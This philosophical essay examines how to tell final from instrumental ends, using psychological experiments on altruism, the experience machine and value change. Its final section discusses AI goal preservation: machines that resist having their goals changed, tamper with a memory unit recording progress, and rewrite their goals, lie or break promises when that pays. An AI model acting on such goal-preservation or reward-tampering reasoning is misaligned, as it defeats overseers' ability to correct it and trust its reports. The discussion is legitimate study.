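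They conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we cannot get these from observing behaviour alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Such assumptions probably rule out the perverse Nadia. But even if we assume that she is fairly good at getting what she wants, we cannot tell whether she wants approval or wants her patients cared for, since she would be sensible on both readings. Simplicity does not help much either, since the approval reading needs fewer ends but more changes of belief.

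Allowing for mistakes also makes it easier to explain away a test. Suppose people stop admiring hospice nurses and Nadia stays in her job. If she wants only approval, nursing should now be worth 0 to her. A defender of the approval reading can reply that she hasn't noticed the change. To keep preferring nursing to a job worth 6, she would have to think it still had more than a 0.6 chance of winning approval worth 10. She might well think so for a month. But if her friends have changed the subject whenever she mentions the hospice for three years, the defender has to explain how someone who cares most about their opinion could be so wrong about it.

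## Experiments that remove the suspected deeper reward

Someone who wants one thing only because it brings another should lose interest once she knows it no longer does. Researchers can therefore remove the reward they suspect a person is really after, keep everything else the same, and see whether she continues.

If a person stops doing something after researchers remove the suspected reward, she may still have wanted to do it partly for its own sake. If she continues, she may want to do it for its own sake, but she may also be acting out of habit or for another reward that the researchers overlooked. They therefore have to remove the likely rewards one after another.

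A removal test shows only what someone wants when she takes it, so to find out whether Nadia acquired a new final end, researchers would have had to test her at the bank and again at the hospice. The best-known removal experiments did not follow anyone through such a change. They are still relevant to fixed-end explanations, because many of these assume that people ultimately want only their own pleasure, relief or standing, and an experiment can provide evidence against that assumption.

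### Rats and spoiled food

The simplest removal tests use rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind without requiring a press. They then put some rats off the food they had worked for, and others off the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

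Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference. No food came during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to food they disliked. They seem to have been pressing the lever to get the food, and to have pressed less because they no longer wanted it.

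Later work by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggests that animals mostly learn that a food has lost its value by tasting it again. Something similar may be true of people. Nadia might know that her friends no longer admire nurses but feel the loss only at the next dinner party. A removal test could therefore give the wrong answer if researchers tell people that a reward is gone but do not give them time to experience its absence.

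Adams found in 1982 that rats with enough training keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Other researchers later produced the same effect after only a little training by giving rats amphetamine beforehand. Like Allport's rats, these animals seem to be acting out of habit.

We can often tell a habit from a final end by what a person does when the usual action stops working. If Allport's reluctant mother ran out of money, she would look for another way to help her son. Someone who flicks a light switch out of habit during a power cut does not look for another one. So persistence is better evidence of a final end when the person finds new ways to pursue it.

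### Elaine and the electric shocks

Daniel Batson's experiments put people in situations that were new to them. He set out to challenge the assumption that people help others because it ultimately benefits themselves (Batson and Shaw, *Evidence for Altruism*, 1991). According to his empathy-altruism hypothesis, people who feel empathy for someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness, want that person to be better off as an end in itself.

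People who feel empathy help more. Most of the experiments that found this were small, but in 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues found it again in a preregistered online study of 680 people. The finding is compatible with egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains that feeling for someone in distress may be unpleasant, and people may help to make the feeling stop.

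If so, they should be just as happy to walk away. In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they believed was live closed-circuit television of another student, Elaine, trying to do a task while getting electric shocks at random intervals. They were actually watching a recording, and Elaine was working with the researchers. After her second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student who was watching to take her place.

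Some of the students could leave if they refused. Others would have to watch Elaine go through more trials. To vary how much empathy they felt, the researchers showed them a questionnaire about Elaine's values and interests, which were either very like their own or very different. Each of the four groups had eleven students. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
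|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who felt little empathy left when they could, as people would if they wanted to stop feeling uncomfortable. Their choice also shows that leaving was an attractive option. Yet nearly all the students who felt a lot of empathy stayed to help when they could have left. Eleven is a small group, but Batson and colleagues found the same pattern in several further experiments, with a different person in need and another way of making it easy to leave.

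The pattern did not hold in one experiment, in which the shocks were "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a lot of empathy helped mainly when it was hard to leave. Batson can say that they wanted to spare the victim but wanted even more to avoid the pain themselves. That is reasonable, because a final end can be weak, but it means that a refusal to help cannot by itself refute his hypothesis.

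An egoist could also say that the students expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they left. Few people would expect to feel better if they walked away from their own mother in distress, and Lincoln said much the same about the piglets. In 2009 Stocks and colleagues varied how easily people expected to stop thinking about a suffering person. People who felt empathy helped more even when they expected to stop fairly easily, so they were probably not helping just to get rid of the thought.

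### Reputation, guilt and pride

The approval reading of Nadia resembles the idea that people help because others will think badly of them if they don't. Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this idea in 1986. Students read two notes from Janet Arnold, a very lonely first-year student from out of state. The researchers told some of them to imagine how she felt and others to be objective and concentrate on how she got her message across. The students then received an unexpected invitation to join a study of long-term relationships, which would mean meeting Janet and perhaps becoming her friend.

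For some students, the researchers made refusing as private as possible. The notes came in a sealed envelope, and nobody else would read them. The professor who received their answers apparently didn't know that Janet needed a friend, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. Other students knew that the experimenter would read the notes and that Janet would find out if they refused. In both situations, students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered to spend more time with her than students who had stayed objective.

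So they were probably not helping only to protect their reputation. But a sealed envelope does not remove the imagined approval that Byrnes describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that many people believe God knows what they do in secret and may punish them for refusing to help. Researchers could begin to test this by comparing believers with people who are sure nobody is watching.

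Guilt is another punishment that people suffer in private. In 1988 Batson and colleagues tried to remove it by giving people a good excuse not to help. In one experiment, some students learned that most people before them had refused. Students who felt little empathy used the excuse, but most of those who felt a lot of empathy helped anyway.

The same series of experiments tested whether people help in order to feel proud of having helped. Students expected to do a task that would spare someone electric shocks, but some were then told they would not get the chance. If they had wanted the pride of helping, they should have been disappointed to learn that the person had been spared the shocks anyway. Students who felt a lot of empathy were about as pleased as if they had helped.

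People might also help because they look forward to sharing the other person's happiness. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on this. In the first, students could help a young woman in need. Some expected to hear afterwards whether she was doing better, and others knew they would not. Those who felt a lot of empathy were willing to help even when they would never hear how she got on.

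### Sadness and the feeling of being one

Robert Cialdini and colleagues thought that Batson had overlooked a simpler reward. Seeing someone suffer makes people sad, and most of us have learned that doing a good deed cheers us up. In an experiment published in 1987, students took an inert pill that they believed would keep their mood from changing for a while. These students, who thought that helping could not cheer them up, helped no more when they felt empathy than when they did not. If they had wanted the victim to be better off for her own sake, the pill should have made no difference.

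Batson and colleagues replied in 1989 with a different way of removing the reward. They told some students that an upcoming experience would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Students who wanted only to feel less sad could simply wait. Those who felt a lot of empathy still helped more than the others. The two results are hard to reconcile, though the talk of a mood-altering drug may have distracted Cialdini's students from the person in need. Batson's version seems the fairer test, because a pleasant experience to come is less peculiar to think about than a mood that cannot change.

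In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues proposed that people help those they feel at one with. They showed participants seven pairs of circles, from separate to heavily overlapping, and asked which pair best described their relationship with the person they might help. They also asked how readily participants would use the word "we" for themselves and that person. In three studies, these answers predicted who would help, and empathy seemed to add nothing beyond them. Batson and colleagues found several faults in the methods. When they corrected these faults in two experiments, empathy clearly increased helping.

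Even if Cialdini's results were right, they probably would not make helping selfish. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she and the old woman are the same person. But someone who chooses overlapping circles to show how close she is to her sister still knows that they are two people. The philosopher Joshua May points out that anyone who believed he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional.

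### Whether Batson has refuted egoism

Batson concludes that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, fits all the evidence. He applies Sherlock Holmes's principle that once we have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be true. That principle sets a high standard, because there may always be a reward nobody has thought to remove.

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue that egoists can still explain Batson's results, and they look to evolution for better evidence. Parents who care only about their own feelings will help a child if they notice the danger, feel bad about it, and believe that helping will make them feel better. If any of these steps fails, the child gets no help. Parents who also care directly about the child will help as soon as they notice the danger. Sober and Wilson think natural selection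 would probably have favoured parents with both motives, because they help more reliably.

Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder (2010) do not find this convincing. Natural selection might instead have made the selfish route more reliable, for example by giving parents an unshakeable belief that they will feel terrible unless they help. They think Batson has made real progress but has not settled the matter. Stich and Doris also helped write the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which describes Batson's hypothesis as "in the hunt" and his findings as not conclusive.

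Batson's results need some caution because he usually removed one reward at a time. Suppose a student would help Elaine partly to stop feeling upset, partly to avoid guilt and partly to look kind. If the researchers let her leave, she might still help to avoid guilt and look kind. If they make her choice private, she might still help to avoid guilt and stop feeling upset. An egoist can therefore accept all the results if people have enough selfish motives. But if each motive contributed, removing any one of them should reduce helping somewhat, at least among people who were close to refusing. Groups of eleven are too small to rule out a modest fall, so larger experiments that removed several rewards at once would be more convincing.

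The encyclopedia entry also mentions explanations that are neither egoistic nor altruistic. One is that people have a norm system that makes them want to follow norms about helping as an end in itself. If that is why the students helped, Batson is wrong about altruism, but his results would still count against the view that people want only their own pleasure or standing.

Habit is a greater threat. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggested in 2015 that people sometimes help without aiming at anything, because helping benefited them or their ancestors in the past. Batson's students had presumably never taken electric shocks for a stranger, so they had no habit as specific as an overtrained rat's. They may have had a general habit of agreeing to help people in trouble. But empathy would have to trigger that habit, and being able to leave easily would have to not weaken it, at which point it starts to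 resemble caring about the person.

### The experience machine

In all of these experiments, people who helped could still believe that they had helped. Even someone who gets no further news can enjoy thinking that Elaine or Janet is better off. To rule out this reward, researchers would have to offer people the belief without making it true, as the imaginary pill did for Nadia.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you like for your whole life. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank, and you would not know that the experiences came from a machine. If people want friends and achievements only for how these feel, they should plug in. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

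In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) chose reality over the machine. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as a fear that it would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had said to set such worries aside. Löhr (2018) found that philosophers were no better than laypeople at keeping to the set-up. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople had ignored part of the story or imagined things not in it.

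Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse Nozick's experience machine mainly because they are reluctant to leave the life they know. To test this, he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to say whether they wanted to return to reality. Each version of the story went to 24 students. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 13 per cent chose it. When the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives 54 per cent for a version that did not describe the real life. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they want a real life above all, far more of these students should have chosen to return to reality.

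Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. They could exchange it for the other at no cost, but only about a tenth did. Because the items were assigned by chance, about half the students should have preferred the one they didn't get. De Brigard (2025) writes in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people may also refuse Nozick's experience machine because they dislike risk.

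The prison version tells us little, since someone can value reality and still not want to spend his life in prison for it. The answers about Monaco are more interesting because they are a problem for both sides. A rich artist in Monaco presumably has a pleasant life, so people who wanted only pleasure would have little reason to stay in the machine. Status quo bias weakens the evidence that people want reality for its own sake, but it does not show that they want only pleasure.

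Apparent status quo bias may also be love for particular people. Someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she thought she knew. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports a later survey of 140 people, in which 42 per cent thought they should accept a place in a machine much more enjoyable than ordinary life. When Weijers told another 101 people that their friends and family had all gone into machines of their own, the share rose to 68 per cent. He infers that reality loses much of its value without existing relationships. He may be right, but a hedonist could say that people chose the machine to avoid feeling lonely.

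In his earlier study, Weijers tried to design a version without the bias. His respondents chose for a stranger called Boris, who has already spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, so neither is new to him. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. About 55 per cent thought he should choose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. Weijers compared several versions to see where the difference came from. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 percentage points, and choosing for a stranger and dividing Boris's past equally accounted for 12 each.

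Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone who valued both pleasure and reality could still recommend it. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. This time 73 of 81 people told him to choose reality, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

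The Internet Encyclopedia criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. He had anticipated this and asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If many people had been indifferent, we would also expect about half of them to have picked the machine. A better objection is that people could choose reality in this version without giving anything up. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, but is not quite certain, has a reason to choose the real life just in case. The result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but not that they would give up much for it.

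Rowland and Weijers also asked what would be best for Boris, which is not quite the same as asking what people want. A woman may believe her brother would be better off with a less demanding job and still want him to finish his research, and she may feel the same about her own work. Nozick's original question is closer to a test of final ends because it asks people what they would do.

A hedonist can still explain why people refuse the machine. Matthew Silverstein argues that even the wish to stay in touch with reality comes from a desire for pleasure. The thought of floating in a tank is unpleasant, and people avoid short-term distress even when doing so leaves them much worse off later, as when they put off going to the dentist. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that replacing the machine with a pill raised the share who chose pleasure from 29 to 53 per cent. This may be because pills are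 less frightening than tanks, but the pill also leaves people in the real world with their real friends, so those who chose it were not giving up what Nozick thought they cared about.

It also matters why people find the thought of the machine unpleasant. Some may just dislike electrodes, and they should stop minding if the machine were as comfortable and familiar as a bed. Others may be upset because the children they experienced in the machine would not be real. Butler's reply to the hedonist applies to this second group, since the thought would hardly upset them if they cared only about how having children feels.

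## What measured and reported value change shows

An experiment that removes a suspected reward shows what someone wants on the day she takes part. To find out whether people's values change, psychologists give them questionnaires about what matters in their lives and repeat the questions weeks or years later. The answers often change, but the questions seldom cover whether people want a thing for its own sake.

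### Terminal and instrumental values

In the 1960s the social psychologist Milton Rokeach proposed that a person has many thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, which shape both the attitudes and the person's behaviour. He divided values into terminal values, which are desirable states of existence such as freedom, equality and happiness, and instrumental values, which are desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest or helpful. In his survey, people ranked 36 values by importance.

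Despite their names, Rokeach's terminal and instrumental values do not correspond to final and instrumental ends. Someone may want to be honest even when honesty gets them nothing, which makes it one of their final ends, although Rokeach classed it as an instrumental value. Someone else may want equality, which he classed as a terminal value, only because they expect to be better off in a more equal country. If they become rich and rank equality lower, their final ends may not have changed.

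Other psychologists asked whether people's answers reflect Rokeach's division. In *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* (1987), Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky analysed how 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany rated Rokeach's 36 values, and concluded that people do distinguish the two kinds. But in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Schwartz found no sign of the distinction among 25,863 people in 44 countries. He thinks the earlier result came from the layout of the survey, because people use a rating scale slightly differently when they start a second list. In his own survey, people first picked the most and least important values on each list, which gave them fixed points for rating the rest.

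Schwartz also cites a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values phrased both as nouns and as adjectives, such as "honesty" and "honest". The phrasing made almost no difference to their ratings. He says researchers should perhaps drop the distinction, and calls all values goals.

Rokeach's and Schwartz's surveys don't record why people want wealth. A miser and a man saving for a house might both give it the highest mark, whether it was listed as an end or a means. The results therefore don't show that people fail to distinguish means from ends.

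### Making people dissatisfied with themselves

Rokeach also tried to change people's values with a method called self-confrontation. In the best-known version, students ranked their values and then looked at how they had placed freedom and equality. According to McLellan's dissertation on the method, people received their own rankings, their peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation of both. The interpretation made people look bad, for instance by suggesting that they were selfish.

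The procedure raised the rankings of equality and freedom, and the effect could last for weeks. In McLellan's own experiment, people ranked their values three weeks before the session and four weeks after it. He used a control group to separate the session's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

In another dissertation, Brown tried to find out which part of the argument changed people's values. When he replaced freedom with happiness, people still came to value equality more over the next six weeks. When he also removed the references to civil rights, they showed no more change than the control group. Brown suggested that the mention of civil rights had made people feel strongly that they were selfish, and that this feeling had changed their values. But the people who came to value equality more did not become more favourable to civil rights. We might have expected them to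 if they had begun to want equality for its own sake.

Rokeach himself thought the method worked by making people aware of a conflict they already had. A student who thinks of herself as fair sees that she has put equality near the bottom of her list, becomes dissatisfied with herself, and moves it up. On this account, she did not need a new final end to change her ranking. She already wanted to be fair, and she may now see more clearly what fairness requires. That resembles specification, or the adjustment of ends to fit one another that Petersen describes. Alternatively, she may only want to stop feeling bad about herself, and moving equality up a list is a very easy way to do that.

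One of Rokeach's findings casts doubt on his explanation. Bardi and Goodwin report in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that people's values changed about as much whether or not they accepted the experimenter's interpretation. A student who does not believe that her ranking shows her to be selfish has little apparent reason to correct it. She may instead have learned from her peers' rankings and the experimenter's comments which answers people admire. Still, the method seems more likely to have made people's rankings fit their picture of themselves than to have given them a new final end in one session. But the rankings alone cannot rule out that people changed their answers to look good to the experimenter.

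### Two routes to a different score

In their general model of how values change, Bardi and Goodwin define a change of value as a change in how someone rates or ranks it on a questionnaire. A person's score can depend on what happens to be on her mind. They count such a shift as a real but temporary change because, they argue, the value is more important to her at that moment.

Their model has an automatic route to value change and an effortful one. On the automatic route, something in a person's surroundings brings a value to mind without her noticing. If this happens often enough, she comes to see more and more situations in terms of that value. Language can bring values to mind in this way. Among Chinese people fluent in English, those who answered a values survey in English gave more weight to individualistic values than those who answered in Chinese. Answering one survey in English does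 not give anyone a new final end, but an immigrant who hears English every day for twenty years may come to care about independence in a lasting way, much as Mill's miser came to care about money.

The effortful route begins when something makes people think about a value, which most people rarely do. Gregory Maio and James Olson found that asking people for the reasons behind their values could change those values, except when people already had good arguments for them. These people had presumably thought about the matter before, so they learned nothing new from being asked.

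Bardi and Goodwin also write that people tend to adapt to their circumstances, caring less about values they cannot pursue and more about values that their surroundings reward. In a study by Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work placed more value on self-direction ten years later. People who have less security, however, value it more. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Finnish students and schoolchildren rated security as more important than similar groups had before.

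A fixed-end explanation fits the Finnish students well. They probably wanted to be safe just as much in August, but had less reason to think about it. The explanation fits Kohn and Schooler's employees less well. Some may have rated self-direction highly because it helped them keep their jobs, but others may have come to enjoy making their own decisions and want to keep doing so in retirement. Under Bardi and Goodwin's definition, all of these are changes of value, because a change in what someone wants for its own sake and a change in what she needs most urgently can produce the same score.

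### Following people for years

Long-term studies show how much people's scores change outside the laboratory. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022) followed adults from 2008 to 2020 and reported the correlation between their answers in different rounds of the survey. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if people's earlier positions don't predict their later ones. Across nine kinds of value, the average correlation was about 0.53 between one round and the next, usually one to three years later, and 0.44 between the first round and the last.

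At first sight, people's values seem to change a great deal in a year or two. But if all of that movement were lasting change, it would build up. With six gaps between rounds, the correlation over the whole period should be roughly 0.53 multiplied by itself six times, which is about 0.02. Since it was 0.44, much of the movement must have been temporary, or the result of mood and careless answers. Suppose that each answer reflects a lasting priority, which changes slowly, and some random noise:

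measured correlation = reliability × (stability over one gap)^(number of gaps)

A reliability of 0.55 and a stability of 0.965 fit both figures:

one gap: 0.55 × 0.965 = 0.53

six gaps: 0.55 × 0.965⁶ = 0.44

The correlation between people's lasting priorities in 2008 and 2020 would then be 0.965⁶, or about 0.8. This calculation is rough, and other assumptions would also fit, such as that some priorities never change and others change quickly. But it suggests that most adults in the study kept broadly the same priorities for twelve years, and that a smaller amount of real change occurred.

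Values also seem to settle as people get older. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) used German surveys that began in 1990, when participants were about 21. For values such as tradition and security, the correlation between successive rounds rose from 0.46 to 0.72 by the time they were in their forties. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, studied 2,875 Australians over two years and found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable.

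Even people's most important and stable values may be means rather than final ends. Someone who needs a wage to feed her children may value her job highly for thirty years without wanting it for its own sake.

Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. If everyone in a generation came to care less about success by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) summarises evidence that teenagers become more concerned with themselves and their own growth and less with other people and stability, and that this trend reverses in adulthood. An adult with children and a mortgage has more reason to want stability than a teenager does, so part of the reversal may be a change of means, though love for the children is harder to explain that way.

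Bardi and Goodwin report that Australians who went through more life-changing events over two years also changed their values more. This fits both readings of Nadia equally well. Her father's death might have made her care about the dying (the new-end reading), but a major event can also bring new friends with different standards (the approval reading). On either reading, she might have rated "helpful" 3 at the bank and 6 at the hospice. It would be better to ask her both times how much she would want to help if it brought her nothing else, though we would still have to decide how far to trust her answers.

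### Explaining choices nobody made

In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little access to the causes of their own behaviour. When asked why they did something, they tend to give whatever reason seems plausible, much as an observer would. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* gives the example of a magician who forces a volunteer to pick a particular option. The volunteer says afterwards that he chose freely.

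Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magician's trick to reverse moral statements that people had already rated. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that governments should not be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The statements to be reversed were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered the opposite statements next to the same marks. The researchers then asked people to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

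People corrected just under half of the reversed answers, usually by saying they must have misread the question. But 69 per cent of them accepted at least one reversal. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, judged how people defended their answers. All three agreed that 53 per cent of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

These people were defending a view they had rejected a few minutes earlier, so they could not have been reporting the reasons for their original answers. Yet they seem to have been sincere. Nadia might explain her move from the bank to the hospice in the same way. She may have heard many stories about people who discover what really matters, and such a story may seem true to her whatever actually made her leave.

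The experiment is weaker evidence about ends that people have lived by for years. Nadia, for example, would presumably notice if a researcher told her that she still worked at the bank and asked why she liked it. Participants noticed reversals more often when they had marked a stronger opinion, although they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Politically active people noticed reversals about current issues more often than reversals of general principles. It was also reasonable for participants to trust a form with their own marks on it.

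Explaining a choice can also change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which people explained a choice they had not made and, seconds later, liked the option more than before. Something similar can happen when people write an essay in support of a value. Bardi and Goodwin note that these people think they have realised how much the value already mattered to them, and don't think they are changing their values. So when Nadia says she has always cared about the dying, she may be right, or she may have acquired the concern partly by saying so.

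### The true self

Observers make a related mistake about other people. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to judge whether a change in someone's behaviour reflected that person's true self. Participants were more likely to think so when the change was morally good. What counted as good depended on the observer, and liberals and conservatives were each more inclined to see a true self in changes towards their own political values.

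Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and found the same patterns. When people had to choose between the true self and a more superficial one, the advantage of good changes over bad ones was about half as large as in the original studies (effect size 0.20 compared with 0.39). The effect of political views was much larger (0.35 compared with 0.04). They had changed the rating scale and let people call themselves independent instead of liberal or conservative, which may explain part of the difference.

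*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (George Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports five experiments in which believing in a good true self also changed people's judgements about what someone else valued. An observer who admires hospice nurses may therefore find it obvious that Nadia valued caring for the dying all along. Her former boss, who thinks she has thrown her life away, may find it just as obvious that grief turned her into someone else. They could know the same facts about her and disagree only about whether nursing was a good choice.

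This tendency makes people too ready to accept one kind of fixed-end explanation, in which a person who changes for the better has discovered an end she already had. It does not favour the approval reading, in which Nadia's deepest motive is less admirable than her behaviour. Someone who believes that reading may be biased in other ways, for example by a wish not to seem naive.

Nadia may have cared about the dying since childhood. The best evidence would come from before she changed, for example if she used to visit a sick neighbour when she worked at the bank and told no one. Suppose instead a hospice nurse retrains as a banker and says she has finally found out what matters to her. If we would want evidence before believing she had loved banking all along, we should want the same evidence about Nadia.

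## Whether an agent has reason to keep its final ends

Suppose someone had warned Nadia, when she was a contented banker, that sitting with dying people would make her care about them and lose interest in her career. Few of us would have advised her to stay away to protect her ambition. But a standard argument about artificial agents implies that she had a reason to stay away, at least if she wanted success for its own sake.

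### Judging a new goal by the present one

An agent that keeps its final ends will usually do more to achieve them in the future. Bostrom infers that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final ends, which he calls goal-content integrity and others call goal preservation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of a powerful machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone made it want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so by default it will try to stop anyone from changing its goal. The argument applies only to final ends, because an agent should drop an instrumental end as soon as it finds a better means.

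Häggström describes a paperclip machine that considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. Because it has not switched yet, its criterion is still the number of paperclips, and it will usually make more of them by keeping its current goal. Greater intelligence would not lead it to a different answer, because it would only help the machine predict more accurately how few paperclips it would make if it switched.

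The machine has reason to keep its goal even without being attached to it, because continuing to want paperclips is a means to having more of them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. This bias can be outweighed, and an agent with several final ends may have to sacrifice one for another. If Nadia loved her father, she had good reason to sit with him in the hospice even if doing so would weaken her ambition.

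The argument also assumes that the machine wants paperclips, and not just to satisfy whatever goal it has. An agent that wanted only to be satisfied should switch to the easiest goal it could find. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss a similar case, in which a machine has a memory unit that records its progress towards a goal. The machine discovers that it can raise the reading by tampering with the unit, and stops pursuing the goal. They conclude that it only ever wanted a high reading, and that progress was a means to one. This fixed-end explanation may be right, since a high reading is a definite thing to want. But we could check it by finding out whether the machine had known how to tamper all along. If it had known for years and left the unit alone, the explanation would be harder to believe.

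### Giving up a goal in order to serve it

If an agent keeps its goal only because doing so helps achieve that goal, it should give the goal up when giving it up would achieve more. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine kidnaps the paperclip machine and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The kidnapper can read its source code, so pretending would not work. If the paperclip machine refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip the kidnapper comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip machine rewrites its goal.

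Häggström notes that the machine would give in to the blackmail under either of the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It would apparently refuse under functional decision theory, which is newer and controversial. Supporters of that theory designed it partly to make agents immune to such blackmail, since a kidnapper gains nothing by threatening a machine that the kidnapper knows will refuse.

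Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals:

- Others can perceive its goals and will treat it better if it has different ones. For example, partners may make deals with it only if it really wants to keep its commitments.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
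- Part of its goal takes up a lot of memory or processing and will almost certainly never make a difference, so it deletes that part.

Miller and colleagues develop the first of these. They think that an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects to do better by the old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly observe. In one of their examples, a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose that her being nice is worth 10 to the machine and the reward costs it 3. Once she has been nice, it can pay and end up with 7, or break its promise and keep 10. It will break its promise, and Alice can foresee this, so she is mean and the machine gets 0. Now suppose that it visibly gives itself an aversion to breaking promises, worth 5:

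keeping the promise: 10 − 3 = 7

breaking the promise: 10 − 5 = 5

Alice can see that the machine will now pay, so she is nice. The machine gets 7 instead of 0, measured by its old goal.

A reputation for honesty can sometimes give others enough reason to trust an agent without any change in its goals. But Miller and colleagues point out that reputation is a weaker guarantee when the agent can rewrite itself. If it cheats Alice and loses everyone's trust, it can regain that trust by giving itself an aversion to cheating afterward, so it has less to lose by cheating now.

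The machine would want to acquire only as much honesty as serves its old goal, so it would not make itself honest about everything. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and only raids the fields if he is unsure. A machine that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak. If the machine loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 3 when the fields are raided, it loses 5 on average if everyone knows it is honest and 3 if everyone knows it is a liar.

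The paper also describes changes to a machine's final goals that would make it a tougher negotiator or a poor target for blackmail. In another example, a machine that wants more paperclips to exist expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone know. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips, as the machine originally wanted.

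Miller and colleagues regard such changes of goal as exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, because a more intelligent machine would better understand which changes would benefit it. They distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, and the weak version holds that each such combination is possible in some environment. Their examples count only against the strong version, because a machine far more powerful than everything around it would have no need to impress anyone and could keep its goal.

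### Ends adopted as means

When the paperclip machine gives in to its kidnapper, its final end changes. It would go on looking after ecosystems even if the kidnapper broke down the next day and the heap of paperclips rusted away. But it acquired this end for the sake of paperclips. So a change of values can be a means to an old end even when the new end is final.

People cannot rewrite themselves, but they can do something similar slowly. Imagine a trader who wants only money and notices that his customers can usually tell who is honest. He joins a firm of scrupulous people, copies them, and after ten years cannot bear to cheat anyone. He now keeps his word even when it costs him money and nobody would find out if he broke it. A removal test like Batson's would show that he wants to be honest for its own sake, although he set out to become honest for the money.

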